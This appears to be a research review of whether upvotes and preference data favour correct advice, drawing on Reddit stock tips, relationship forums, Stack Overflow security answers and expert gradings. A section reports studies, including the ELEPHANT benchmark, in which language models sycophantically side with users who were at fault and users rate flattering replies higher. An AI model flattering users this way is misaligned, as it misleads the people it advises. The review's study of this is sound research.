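Skill also persisted when the team compared first-year estimates with estimates from the whole sample, but this test is lenient because the whole sample includes the first year. Skilled posters were available on the same site, and users could have chosen better by looking at how much a person posted and how positive the posts were. This is stronger evidence of a systematic error than a list of popular tips that failed, but it concerns how people choose an adviser, not how they choose between two pieces of advice.

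Popular advisers are not always less skilled. Hull and Qi, in *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, used records of investment decisions in four Nordic countries and found that people tended to follow influencers with high Sharpe ratios. The Sharpe ratio is the return above a safe interest rate, divided by how much the returns fluctuate. These investors also preferred influencers who traded often, shared their language or country, and were male. If people can see an adviser's results, they may well consider them along with other traits.

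### WallStreetBets before and after GameStop

Reddit's forum for high-risk trading, r/wallstreetbets, is closer to the sources of preference data because its members vote on posts and comments. Some posts are labeled "due diligence" (DD), which should mean that the author has researched a company and makes a clear recommendation. Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues (2024) found in *Place Your Bets?* that these posts predicted returns until January 2021 but not afterward.

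Before the GameStop squeeze of January 2021, professional investors had bet heavily against the video game retailer by borrowing its shares and selling them. Forum members bought the shares, the price rose, and many professionals had to buy shares back to limit their losses, which raised the price further. The price went from about $17 on 5 January to a peak of $483 on 28 January.

The investment blog Alpha Architect gives figures from an April 2023 draft of Bradley and colleagues' paper, which covered 5,015 reports from July 2018 to June 2021. Before the squeeze, each additional buy recommendation was followed by a return 5.17% higher over the next month, or 2.33% higher excluding GameStop and the cinema chain AMC. After the squeeze, the relationship disappeared. According to Such Science's *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021*, the reports had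 also predicted company earnings before the squeeze, so it is less likely that their earlier success came only from members pushing prices up.

Meanwhile, the forum grew from 500,000 members in July 2018 to 10.7 million in June 2021, and Bradley and colleagues think that many newcomers hoped to repeat the squeeze. The share of reports based on pushing a price up, rather than on the company's business, rose by 165%, and the share about attention-grabbing companies rose by 75%. Buy recommendations rose from 88% to 95% of reports. Accuracy fell mainly in the reports about price pressure and attention-grabbing companies.

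A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the newcomers' effect from everything else that changed in the market that winter. But Alpha Architect notes that Seeking Alpha, a site where editors review investment articles, did not increase its coverage of speculative shares after the squeeze. The shift was therefore not common to all investing sites.

*Place your bets?* (2021), the team's first draft, reported that prices drifted up by nearly 5% over the quarter after a buy recommendation, and concluded that both the forum's posters and its users were skilled. The published paper limits the favorable findings to the period before GameStop.

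Wildi's Oxford master's thesis, *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?* (2024), found that the forum's recommendations did not predict returns even before 2021. Wildi read every candidate DD post, rejected about 40% as not really research, and tested the remaining 3,650. With four "meme stocks" left out, because the forum itself had moved their prices, the estimated effect of a bullish post on the next four weeks' return was −0.3%, with a 95% range of roughly −1.6% to +1.0%. Bradley and colleagues' estimate of 2.33% lies outside that range.

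Wildi suspects that Bradley and colleagues' finding was a false positive, because some of their estimates were significant only at the 10% level. But the two analyses also differ in which posts they include and what they control for. Wildi's stricter criteria for research should also have made good advice easier to find. It is still unclear whether the forum's research was ever useful.

They agree more about 2021. Wildi found that bullish reports from that year preceded returns about 4% lower over four weeks and 8% lower over twelve, again excluding the meme stocks. With those stocks included, the twelve-week result was positive but too uncertain to interpret. Someone who had bet against every popular tip might therefore have lost everything on GameStop. Wildi also notes that members were looking for companies that professionals had bet against, and that such companies may do badly for reasons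 unrelated to the forum.

Members seem mostly to follow prices. In *Wisdom of the Crowds or Ignorance of the Masses?*, Semenova, Gorduza and colleagues (2023) added up each share's abnormal returns over seven days. The total usually rose before people posted about the share and dropped sharply afterwards. This suggests that much of the gain came before the tip. It does not show that buyers lost money, because a seven-day total falls whenever the best days pass out of the window. They also grouped shares by whether the same people posted about them. Posts about shares in the large groups generally predicted prices wrongly, while posts about those in some small, specialised groups did better.

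### Why other studies find good advice

In the best-known favourable result, Hailiang Chen and colleagues found in 2014 that opinions in Seeking Alpha articles predicted later returns and earnings surprises, which are differences between a company's profits and analysts' forecasts. Kakhbod and colleagues cite later work that used mixture models to estimate that 56% of Seeking Alpha's authors and about 94% of professional analysts are skilled, compared with fewer than 30% of StockTwits posters. The methods differ, so these gaps are approximate. They also mention a 2020 study in which StockTwits users outperformed Seeking Alpha users.

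Editing is one likely reason for the difference. Seeking Alpha's editors review each article before publication, while WallStreetBets has very little quality control. Incentives are another, because an author with a recognisable name has a reputation to protect, while an anonymous Reddit user can promote a share, sell it and come back under another name.

Other favourable results owe more to how the researchers measured success. In *Should You Take Investment Advice From WallStreetBets?*, Buz and de Melo (2021) reported that a portfolio of the forum's most popular shares grew by about 200% over three years and 480% over the last year, far more than the S&P 500 index of large American companies. If both figures describe one portfolio held throughout, it must have lost almost half its value in the first two years. Wildi objects that the researchers chose the shares for their popularity between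 2018 and 2021 and measured returns over the same years. Shares often become popular because they have risen, so the portfolio would look good even if nobody on the forum could predict anything. The researchers also appear not to have adjusted for risk.

A second study by the same pair avoids part of this problem. *Democratization of Retail Trading* (Buz and de Melo, 2023) compared recommendations on WallStreetBets with more than 16,000 from investment banks, using only companies in the S&P 500. The forum's average returns were competitive with those of the best banks, and it did better than almost all of them at spotting the top-performing shares. But the list of companies dates from March 2022, the end of the period, so it favours businesses that had grown large enough to be in the index, which raises returns for both the forum and the banks. The comparison with the banks is therefore more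 informative than the returns themselves, although matching bank analysts does not imply a positive alpha.

Adjusting for risk makes most of the gains disappear. Alpha Architect also describes a study in which Ryan Chacon, Thibaut Morillon and Ruixiang Wang tested about 221,000 recommendations on WallStreetBets from 2012 to early 2021. A portfolio that bought the forum's "buys" and bet against its "sells" had an alpha indistinguishable from zero, whether it held the shares for a day or a year. The "buys" alone had a negative alpha at every holding period. The results before 2021 were similar, which supports Wildi's view of the earlier years, although the study covered all recommendations, not only research reports.

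In a wider sample, risk-adjusted returns depended on the holding period. Between 2008 and 2022, a portfolio of the shares recommended on Reddit's three largest investing forums, weighted by the number of posts, earned more than the market on average but with much larger swings. After adjustment for common risks, its excess return was not distinguishable from zero over short holding periods and significantly negative over long ones. This is consistent with people buying shares after a rise and holding them while the price falls back.

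Some of these investors may not be mistaken. The recommended shares resemble lottery tickets, with many small losses and a few enormous gains. Under cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 account of how people value gambles, people would value the Reddit portfolio above the market because they give extra weight to small chances of large gains. A member who knowingly pays for a small chance of becoming rich has unusual tastes, while someone who upvotes the same share because they expect it to beat the market has probably made an error. The vote looks the same in both cases. The distinction matters less if a model passes the tip on to someone who asked where to keep their savings.

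### Followers are not votes between two answers

None of these studies compares two answers to the same question, as a preference pair does. Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers, and the Reddit portfolios were based on the number of posts. In their 2023 study, Buz and de Melo collected each post's vote score but gave every relevant post equal weight, though they note that visitors see the most upvoted recent posts by default. Their results therefore describe what members wrote more than what they approved.

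The closest thing to a vote in this research is agreement among commenters, and the result is the opposite of the one from StockTwits. According to Such Science, Bradley and colleagues found that reports before the squeeze predicted returns better when commenters agreed with them, so approval carried some useful information at that time. Wildi found almost no relationship between the number of comments in a post's first 24 hours and later returns. But comments can be favorable or critical, so their number measures attention rather than approval.

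*Finfluencer engagement is not evidence of credibility* (Malinga, 2026) reports on 1,764 finance videos that the consultancy Legalaes checked against its own criteria. The 29% that Legalaes judged misleading averaged about 556,000 views, compared with 326,000 for the rest. A few very popular videos could account for much of this gap, and the figures don't measure whether viewers liked the advice or lost money on it.

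There is some reason to doubt the voters' judgment. Carl (2026), in *Getting investing advice from social leads to false confidence*, describes University of Georgia research in which people who relied on social media for investment advice were more confident but knew less. The research does not show that social media caused either difference, but it suggests that giving more weight to confident voters would be a poor way to correct for their errors.

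The main cause of popularity on StockTwits is the number of posts someone has written. Preference pairs normally leave out that number, so a reward model cannot directly learn to favour prolific authors. It could learn to favour optimism, which is visible in the text, but optimism had only a small effect on the number of followers. The link between popularity and poor skill could therefore be weaker in preference pairs than among StockTwits accounts. It could also be stronger, if readers who compare two tips side by side favour confident promises more than followers do.

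Much of the financial advice on forums is not about picking shares. For example, experts have a fairly standard answer to whether someone should pay off a credit card before investing, and a month of share prices cannot show whether a forum's answer is right. A crowd that is poor at predicting GameStop's share price may be good at answering this kind of question. SHP-2 contains forums for both kinds of advice, so a result for one should not be assumed to hold for the other.

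These studies all examine advice written by people, and do not measure whether a language model trained on votes recommends worse investments. A first step would be to collect pairs of r/stocks answers that recommend different shares in reply to the same question, and compare the answers' vote scores with the shares' abnormal returns over the following month and year. With prices as noisy as in the earlier example, this would need many hundreds of pairs, spread over several years so that one market boom did not determine the result.

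## Is the relationship advice that people approve bad advice?

Relationship advice can't be checked against a public record, as a share tip can be checked against the share's price a month later. Many Reddit users still believe that the site's relationship forums give bad advice, because they say the popular answer to almost any problem is to break up. In 2025 George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, checked whether breaking up is the popular answer.

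### Half of the top comments say to leave

Pirate Wires' *Is Technology Destroying Marriage?* (2025), which draws on an interview with Shao, describes how he took the posts on r/relationship_advice since 2010, picked out the most upvoted comments, and had an AI model sort them by the kind of advice they gave. The share of comments telling the poster to end the relationship or cut contact has risen to about half. Comments recommending therapy or firmer boundaries have also become more common, while nearly every other kind has declined, including advice to talk, compromise or give each other space.

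Logan Levkoff, a relationship and sexuality expert, writes in the column *Love, Unpacked with Logan* that the sample contains 1.1 million comments spanning 15 years. A trend across that many comments is unlikely to be noise. But a large sample doesn't correct for consistent sorting mistakes, and it is unclear how often the AI model put a comment in the wrong category.

The chart also doesn't show that voters prefer this advice. If half of all comments on the forum tell people to leave, half of the top comments would too, even if voters ignored the advice and upvoted whatever was funniest. A more useful figure would be how often "leave him" outscores "talk to him" under the same post.

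Even if voters do prefer advice to break up, that advice may be right. Some posts describe serious wrongs. In one, a boyfriend had stolen the money that the poster was saving for vet bills. The top comment said to dump him and call the police, and many friends would probably have agreed. Other cases are harder to judge. A 23-year-old man wrote that his girlfriend of two years was struggling with anxiety and depression, and he had begun to feel more like her father than her boyfriend. Every comment advised him to break up. Pirate Wires finds the unanimity suspicious but concedes that nobody knows whether the advice was wrong.

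People with serious problems may also be more likely to post. The best evidence comes from *Dirty Laundry*, an analysis by Entwistle, Horn and colleagues of 184,631 posts on a sister forum, r/relationships. It found that problems occurred there at rates closer to those in the general population than to those in couples counselling. This counts against the idea that only extreme cases reach the forum. But counselling understates how common abuse is. According to figures the paper cites, about 1% of couples in counselling or similar programmes raise abuse as a problem, while 5 to 6% of Americans experience abuse or violence from a partner in a given year. If the forum's rate is closer to the second figure, its readers see more cases in which leaving is sensible than a counsellor would.

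The voters also hear only one side. In *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*, Reagle describes a husband who recognised his wife's post on a YouTube channel that reads out Reddit posts. He found many unkind comments about himself and asked her for a chance to give his side. Neither of them yet knew about a mix-up of babies that later came to light, so the commenters were judging him without knowing about it either.

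The rise in advice to leave is even weaker evidence of error than how common that advice is, because the posts may have changed. Suppose that commenters always advise leaving in 80% of serious cases and 20% of mild ones (both figures are invented). If serious cases grow from a sixth of posts to half, advice to leave rises from 30% to 50% without anyone's standards changing. There are several reasons to think the mix did change. Some users complain that people now post AI-written stories with obvious villains to attract attention. In *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, Reagle (2025) recounts that some of r/relationship_advice's moderators took over r/relationships in 2015 to create a more mature forum, which may have drawn away the milder questions. Reagle also warns that the archives of old Reddit posts are incomplete, and that people collected parts of them with different tools at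 different times.

Most importantly, nobody recorded what happened to the posters afterwards. Some return with an update, and a popular forum, r/BestofRedditorUpdates, collects these updates. But people with a dramatic ending are probably more likely to return, and the forum's members pick the stories they think are worth retelling. Without outcomes, Shao's chart fits both readings that Levkoff considers. Commenters may have become better at recognising unhealthy relationships, or less willing to put up with the ordinary difficulties of a healthy one. She believes the second, but her reasons concern modern dating in general rather than the advice commenters give.

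### What happened when a coin told people to leave

The best available outcome data come from an experiment unrelated to forum advice, Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2020). In January 2013, Levitt, an economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, launched a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin to help them make it. He recruited participants for about a year through his podcast, the press, Reddit and other places. They made 22,511 usable tosses, 1,686 of them on whether to break up. For simplicity, "heads" here means the result in favor of making the change. Levitt surveyed participants two and six months after the toss.

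Simply comparing people who left with people who stayed would be misleading, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The coin solves this problem, since chance alone decided who got heads. Many people ignored it, so Levitt divided the difference in happiness by the difference in behaviour:

effect of leaving = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who left after heads − share who left after tails)

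At six months, people assigned by the coin toss to break up were 15.7 percentage points more likely to have done so. Levitt's estimates imply that they were also about 0.42 points happier. Dividing 0.42 by 0.157 gives an effect of 2.7 points for people whose decision the coin changed. The happiness scale runs from 1 to 10 in Levitt's 2016 working paper, although the published article also refers to a seven-point scale. People whose decision the coin changed were also more likely to think they had decided correctly and were better off than six months earlier.

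The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 1.26 and a 95% range of about 0.2 to 5.2 points. At two months the effect was only 0.6 points (standard error 0.8), which is indistinguishable from zero. Levitt also estimated effects for 20 separate questions, so about one could look significant by chance. The combined result for all the important decisions, such as quitting a job or moving, is more reliable, at 2.2 points with a standard error of 0.65. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes.

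If Levitt is right, a crowd that leans towards "leave" could be correcting a mistake that people make on their own. But his result applies only to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them, and these were mostly young, educated men who liked *Freakonomics*. It is weak evidence about someone who is fairly happy and posts after one bad argument. Levitt also received fewer replies at six months than at two (8,159 against 13,935 across all questions), and people who regretted leaving may have been less likely to reply. Six months is also short compared with a long marriage, and he asked about the happiness of the person who tossed the coin but not that of their partner.

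No outcome data support the claim that "leave" is popular but wrong advice. The best randomised evidence, though weak, suggests that undecided people who left were happier. This shifts the burden of proof slightly towards critics of the advice, but it doesn't show that Reddit's voters are right, because the experiment never compared popular advice with unpopular advice.

### The person who asked prefers to be told they were right

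Unlike most forum voters, a chatbot user who rates relationship advice has a personal interest in the answer.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects ratings in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. The final version appeared in *Science* in March 2026. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. In all four, the forum had blamed the poster, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed what they had done, or a reply that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot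 set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
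| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Repairing the relationship meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. People who received sycophantic replies also trusted the adviser more and were about 13% more willing to return. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed how far the replies shifted their judgment. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

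Whether the sycophantic reply did harm depends on who was at fault. In the first two experiments, the only evidence that the poster was wrong was the forum's verdict. In the third, nobody established who was wrong, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. There was also no neutral reply for comparison, so critical replies may have caused part of the gap by making people too ready to apologise. The team says participants often took neutral replies as approval.

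The ratings are informative even without a verdict on who was at fault. In the third experiment, roughly the same share of people in each group should have been at fault, because the team assigned the chatbots at random. People still rated the flattering chatbot higher, so they were rewarding agreement itself. When they were at fault, this pushed their ratings towards the worse answer. The effect was modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale. Each participant rated only one adviser, so the experiments don't show how often people would choose the flattering reply from a pair.

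### Opposite mistakes, sometimes

Forum votes and users' ratings can therefore lead a model in different directions. Readers of r/AmITheAsshole lose nothing by telling a stranger that he behaved badly, so they may be too harsh, and a reward model trained on their votes could learn to blame the user. A reward model trained on users' own ratings could instead learn to excuse them, since people would rather hear that they did nothing wrong and may judge themselves too leniently. Training can also amplify a small bias in either direction.

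When a poster blames an absent partner, the crowd's harshness and the poster's wish for approval can favour the same answer. On r/relationship_advice, the poster is often complaining about someone else, and "dump him" tells her she was right all along. Levkoff thinks strangers can offer immediate validation and a sense of clarity. If the crowd and the poster both favour the same bad answer, a developer who combined their ratings would strengthen the error instead of cancelling it.

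A better check would be the judgment of someone who had heard both partners. Researchers have usually relied on the forum.

### Can a forum's verdict serve as ground truth?

The leading example is a test of language models by an overlapping team. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, define social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. They tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current chatbots. One part of the test uses 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole where the verdict was "You're the Asshole". A language model judges whether each reply comforts the user, avoids giving clear guidance, or accepts the user's account of the situation without question. It judges the forum's top-voted comment in the same way, and the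 score is the difference:

sycophancy score = share of the model's replies that show the behaviour − share of the human replies that show it

A model that behaves exactly like the top commenters scores zero. The models scored about 46 percentage points on average across the three behaviours. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, because it comforted users about as often as the commenters did and was 21 points less likely to accept the user's account.

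*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *ELEPHANT*, called the top comment a "proxy for ground truth". The final version calls crowd judgments a "pragmatic baseline" and leaves open how a model ought to behave. The later wording is safer, but the verdicts are better evidence than their origin on Reddit suggests. People usually tell stories in their own favour, so if most readers still blame the poster after hearing only the poster's side, the other side would probably make the poster look worse. "You're the Asshole" is therefore fairly strong evidence of fault, at least by the standards of Reddit's users. "Not the Asshole" is much weaker evidence, because the other person's account might have changed readers' minds.

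In the *Science* article, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases and humans in 0%. The human figure is 0% because the team chose only posts with a verdict against the poster. Individual readers surely disagreed with some of those verdicts, and a top comment may owe part of its lead to herding. The team reports that its findings hold when paid online workers replace the forum as the baseline. This makes it less likely that Reddit's peculiarities explain the findings, but workers who read the same post lack the same facts.

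A check in *ELEPHANT*, by Cheng and colleagues, depends less on whether the forum was right. They took 1,591 posts where the forum had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards, whatever they are, should not clear both people when its only permitted answers are "Asshole" and "Not the Asshole". On average, the models cleared both in 48% of pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta.

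In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Alexis Wang (2026) audited the pairs during a five-week research course and found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out the insult that made someone guilty, a model may be right to clear that person based on the new story. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Some disputes also have no guilty party, and a model that must choose between two answers cannot give that verdict.

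So the forum's verdicts can show that a model excuses people whom most readers would blame, and the reversed stories show that many models agree with whoever is speaking, but neither can show that the forum gives better advice. This limit matters most for the 3,027 general questions in *ELEPHANT* about relationships, loneliness and similar troubles. Models comforted the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for humans. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the *Science* article, the human replies to these questions came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists. Some of the gap must exist because chatbots are polite and the forum is blunt, and comforting someone before giving good advice does no harm.

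The first version of *ELEPHANT* also counted some advice as sycophantic because of what it recommended. In one example, a woman's boyfriend had taken up vaping, and she felt that everything he said was a lie. The human reply was "End it", arguing that she could not fix his problem and that his stealing her medication should be a deal-breaker. The team gave this as an example of an answer that is not sycophantic. GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help, which the team labelled sycophantic because it would leave her situation unchanged. The human may well have been right about this boyfriend, but a test that rewards advice to leave over advice to talk builds in the preference that critics of Reddit consider a mistake. The final version of the paper drops this measure.

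Researchers continue to use the rest. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 of the posts with guilty verdicts and 1,000 of the reversed pairs to compare chatbots' public apps with the versions that programmers use. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses all 2,000 posts with guilty verdicts to track sycophancy across successive stages of training.

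Using the verdicts to train a model is riskier than using them to test one. Cheng and colleagues tried this in *ELEPHANT* as a possible remedy. They built preference pairs from the models' replies, and where the human reply had not comforted the user, they labelled the less comforting model reply as the better one. Before training on these pairs, Llama-3-8B comforted users 58 points more often than the forum's top commenters did. Afterwards, it comforted them 3 points less often. The training removed the excess by making the commenters' behaviour the target, so if the commenters are too hard on people, the model will be too.

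## Do votes track correctness where an answer can be checked?

The best evidence on how often votes favor the better answer comes from subjects where experts can check the answers. A security expert can read a piece of code and say whether it leaves a program open to attack, and experts can also grade popular answers about medicine, law and science. Relationship advice is harder to check because it has no agreed ground truth.

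### Insecure code with high scores

Programmers copy a lot of code from Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) checked the site's security advice for Java. They found 25,855 pieces of code that probably concerned security, kept those with at least one near-duplicate, and read the remaining 8,690. They called code insecure if it broke any rule on a list, for instance by using an outdated encryption method. They ended up with 953 groups of similar security code, from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure answers.

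The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. The threads with insecure answers also had more views, at over 36,500 compared with 18,713.

Chen and colleagues also ranked all the answers by score and found that neither secure nor insecure answers tended to rank higher (p = 0.97). If you picked one of each at random, they would be about equally likely to have the higher score. The higher average for insecure answers must therefore come from a small number of them with very high scores. For most answers, the votes carried almost no information about security. This is a milder failure than a consistent preference for insecure code, although the few very popular answers are also the ones that most programmers see.

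The site's other signs of quality were little better. Of the answers that askers had accepted, 45% were insecure, the same as for all answers. High reputation was somewhat informative but still unreliable. Users with at least 20,000 reputation points, whom the site trusts to edit other people's posts, wrote 208 of the answers, and 34% of those were insecure, compared with 47% of everyone else's by the paper's figures.

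The worst advice concerned SSL/TLS, the technology that encrypts a connection and checks the identity of the computer at the other end. Of the 505 answers on this subject, 70% were insecure. Programmers typically ask about it because the identity check has failed and stopped their program with an error. One popular fix makes the program accept any identity certificate. This removes the error at once, but it also lets an attacker pose as the bank or shop that the program is trying to reach, and the programmer may never notice the flaw. Chen and colleagues think many people voted for this code because it was simple and got rid of the error, while the secure solution takes more work. The largest group of insecure code consisted of 32 answers with nearly the same fix. Askers had accepted 13 of them, and 25 had no warning in the answer or the comments.

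Age complicates the comparison, because older answers have had longer to collect votes and some recommended methods that experts considered safe at the time. Someone who upvoted such an answer in 2009 could not have recognised the mistake. But the secure answers were only slightly newer on the whole, so age explains little about the typical answer, though it could explain more about the few with very high scores.

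Exposure matters more. Dividing the average score by the average number of views gives about 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones. With this adjustment, insecure answers score about 1.4 times as high as secure ones, down from nearly three times. The correction is rough because the site counts views of the whole thread, and a high score may itself attract visitors.

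Search engines provide many of those visitors. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, had 192 developers search for help with encryption tasks, and found at least a 22.8% chance that one of the top three results led to insecure code. They then altered the search engine to move secure examples up and insecure ones down. In a second study, with 218 developers, those who made more use of the altered version submitted more secure, working code. Developers evidently use what they see first, so an answer's high score may partly reflect where a search engine sent people.

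AI search may now add to this advantage. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers 10,000 questions. The tool, which writes a single reply from many Reddit threads, strongly favored comments that were already prominent.

Chen and colleagues also compared answers to different questions, so an insecure answer with 40 points may have come from a thread with no secure answer. Their study shows that a high score doesn't indicate that an answer is secure, but it doesn't show how often voters choose an insecure answer over a secure one in the same thread.

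### What experts think of popular answers

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) took questions from two Reddit forums, r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, they paired a highly upvoted answer with one that had fewer upvotes and paid people with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject to say which was better. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and its numbers of pairs and experts.

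| Subject | Pairs | Experts | Judgments in favor of the more upvoted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 | 3 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Biology | 10 | 3 | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Chemistry | 10 | 1 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Economics | 10 | 2 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Law | 10 | 1 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Physics | 10 | 2 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Technology | 10 | 1 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

History and biology are the clearest successes for voting, where experts sided with the voters in 35 of 45 judgments (78%) and agreed fairly well with each other. Across all seven subjects, experts sided with the voters in 74 of 115 judgments (64%). With only 65 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 76%, and the results for single subjects are much less certain. The 40% for technology, for example, comes from one person's judgments of ten pairs.

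The experts were choosing the better answer overall, which was not necessarily the correct one. Xu and colleagues analysed the reasons experts gave in a related comparison of human and AI answers, and found that the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow. Voters and experts may agree partly because both like clear writing.

Most medical studies grade only the top answer, so they cannot show whether voters passed over a better one. Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, had three dermatologists look at 300 photographs from two Reddit skin forums, each with the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis. In 31% of cases, none of the three gave the same diagnosis as the comment. A mismatch doesn't prove the comment wrong, because the dermatologists all agreed in only 52% of cases, as the photographs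 were often poor and the descriptions short. They rated the comments' accuracy at 3.28 out of 5 on average. They could also see the comment before making their own diagnosis, which may have drawn them towards it.

Ameri, Keeling and Salehnejad (2020), in *You Get What You Pay for on Health Care Question and Answer Platforms*, asked whether voting improves a site's answers overall. Two physicians rated 900 health answers from nine websites without knowing which site each came from. Answers were better where the people answering had medical expertise or a financial incentive, but features such as voting made no detectable difference. With only nine sites, the study can't separate the effects of different features very well.

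The evidence on legal advice is thinner. *Crowdsourcing Justice* (Dylag, 2024) examined Reddit discussions of legal problems in Ontario, Canada. According to LexBlog, the advice was "overwhelmingly below" the standard of a licensed lawyer or paralegal, and helpful comments sat beside misleading ones. Dylag still concludes that such advice has a place, because many people cannot afford a lawyer. The comparison with professionals doesn't test whether voters pick out the best comments available, which they could do reliably even if the advice fell well short of a lawyer's.

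### How often do votes point the wrong way?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 studies in *Quality and reliability of cancer- and tumor-related videos on YouTube* and described a "quality–popularity paradox", in which low-quality personal stories often attract more viewers than reliable professional videos. In one study of breast cancer videos, those from organisations had a median quality of 3 out of 5 and about 163,000 views, while those from blogs had a median quality of 2 and about 327,000 views. In another study, of videos on nutrition for children with cancer, quality was negatively correlated with daily views (−0.36 to −0.40).

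But people decide whether to click before they have watched a video, so a view doesn't record their opinion of it. Likes are closer to votes, and the results for them are less discouraging. *Realfood and Cancer* found a modest positive correlation (0.245) between the number of likes and the reliability of videos about diet and cancer, but no clear relationship between likes and a second measure of quality. In *YouTube as a Source of Patient Information for Meningiomas* (a type of brain tumour), videos with misinformation had a lower ratio of likes to dislikes. *Quality, Reliability, and Viewer Engagement of YouTube Videos on Esophageal Cancer* found no significant relationship between quality and views, likes or comments.

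*#Fail* found a similar null result for Instagram posts about nutrition. It checked 510 posts and found inaccuracies in 45%. Posts with higher engagement had almost the same odds of a better accuracy score (odds ratio 1.02, 95% range 0.84 to 1.24), so any real relationship was probably weak.

These studies suggest that votes usually carry little or no information about correctness, and only sometimes consistently favor the worse answer. The link may look weak partly because of the scales used to measure quality. One common scale awards points for naming the author, sources and sponsors, so a correct video that omits them gets a low score.

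### When should a shared error be expected?

Four conditions seem to make a shared error more likely:

1. The cost of a bad answer is delayed or hidden from the voters.
2. The voters cannot check the answer.
3. A confident or entertaining answer competes with a carefully qualified one.
4. Moderation is weak.

This list is an inference from a few studies, not an established result. Nobody has yet used it to predict where a crowd will go wrong, and each condition has exceptions.

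Hidden harm explains the votes for code that accepts any certificate, and it would also help explain votes for bad investment tips, whose losses arrive later. But a wrong answer about the past never harms the readers of r/AskHistorians, and their votes agreed with the experts more often than votes in any other subject. In the Stack Overflow study, too, a weak encryption key is just as invisible as a missing identity check, yet 94% of the answers about asymmetric encryption, which uses one key to lock a message and another to unlock it, were secure. The difference is probably effort, since a programmer can make the key safe by typing a larger number, while a proper identity check takes much more work than switching the check off. Hidden harm therefore seems to matter most when the bad answer also brings an immediate reward.

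**Voters who cannot check** are common on r/explainlikeimfive, where people come because they don't know the answer, but the experts mostly agreed with their votes on biology. Condorcet's reasoning shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters know which of two answers is right and the other 900 guess at random. The right answer will get about 550 votes on average and win more than 99% of the time. Uninformed votes therefore add only random error unless something draws them to the same wrong answer, as working code does on Stack Overflow. Most voters there were programmers, and many could have looked up the flaw, so being able to check doesn't help if people see no reason to.

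A visible credential can steer uninformed voters toward correct answers. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that Reddit users with a label next to their name, especially one marking them as experts, had a high chance of writing the top-scoring comment in a thread, although only 1 to 5% of users had a label. But such labels don't guarantee quality. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* found that at least 45% of the ratings for replies by Reddit users labelled as physicians were negative in nine of ten categories, though the categories included empathy and the use of references as well as medical content.

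A personal stake may also make people check more carefully. In an ovarian cancer forum described in *Exploring Resource-Sharing Behaviors for Finding Relevant Health Resources*, people who had asked for help were more likely to like a reply if it contained useful links, while other members were less likely to. They may have been rewarding sympathy instead.

Confident or entertaining answers have an advantage with voters who lack the knowledge to judge anything else. Xu and colleagues compared 50 explanations that their experts gave for choosing an answer with 50 from ordinary paid workers who had judged answers for an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the workers 20 times. The workers more often chose an answer because it was short and specific, even though a short answer may leave out something important. But a preference for confident writing does not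 always lead voters to choose wrong answers. *Identifying the social signals* found that voters on r/AskHistorians and r/askscience favored comments with fewer words such as "think" and "know", which may mean that they like plain assertion too. The moderators of r/AskHistorians expect citations, so a confident answer there usually needs some evidence.

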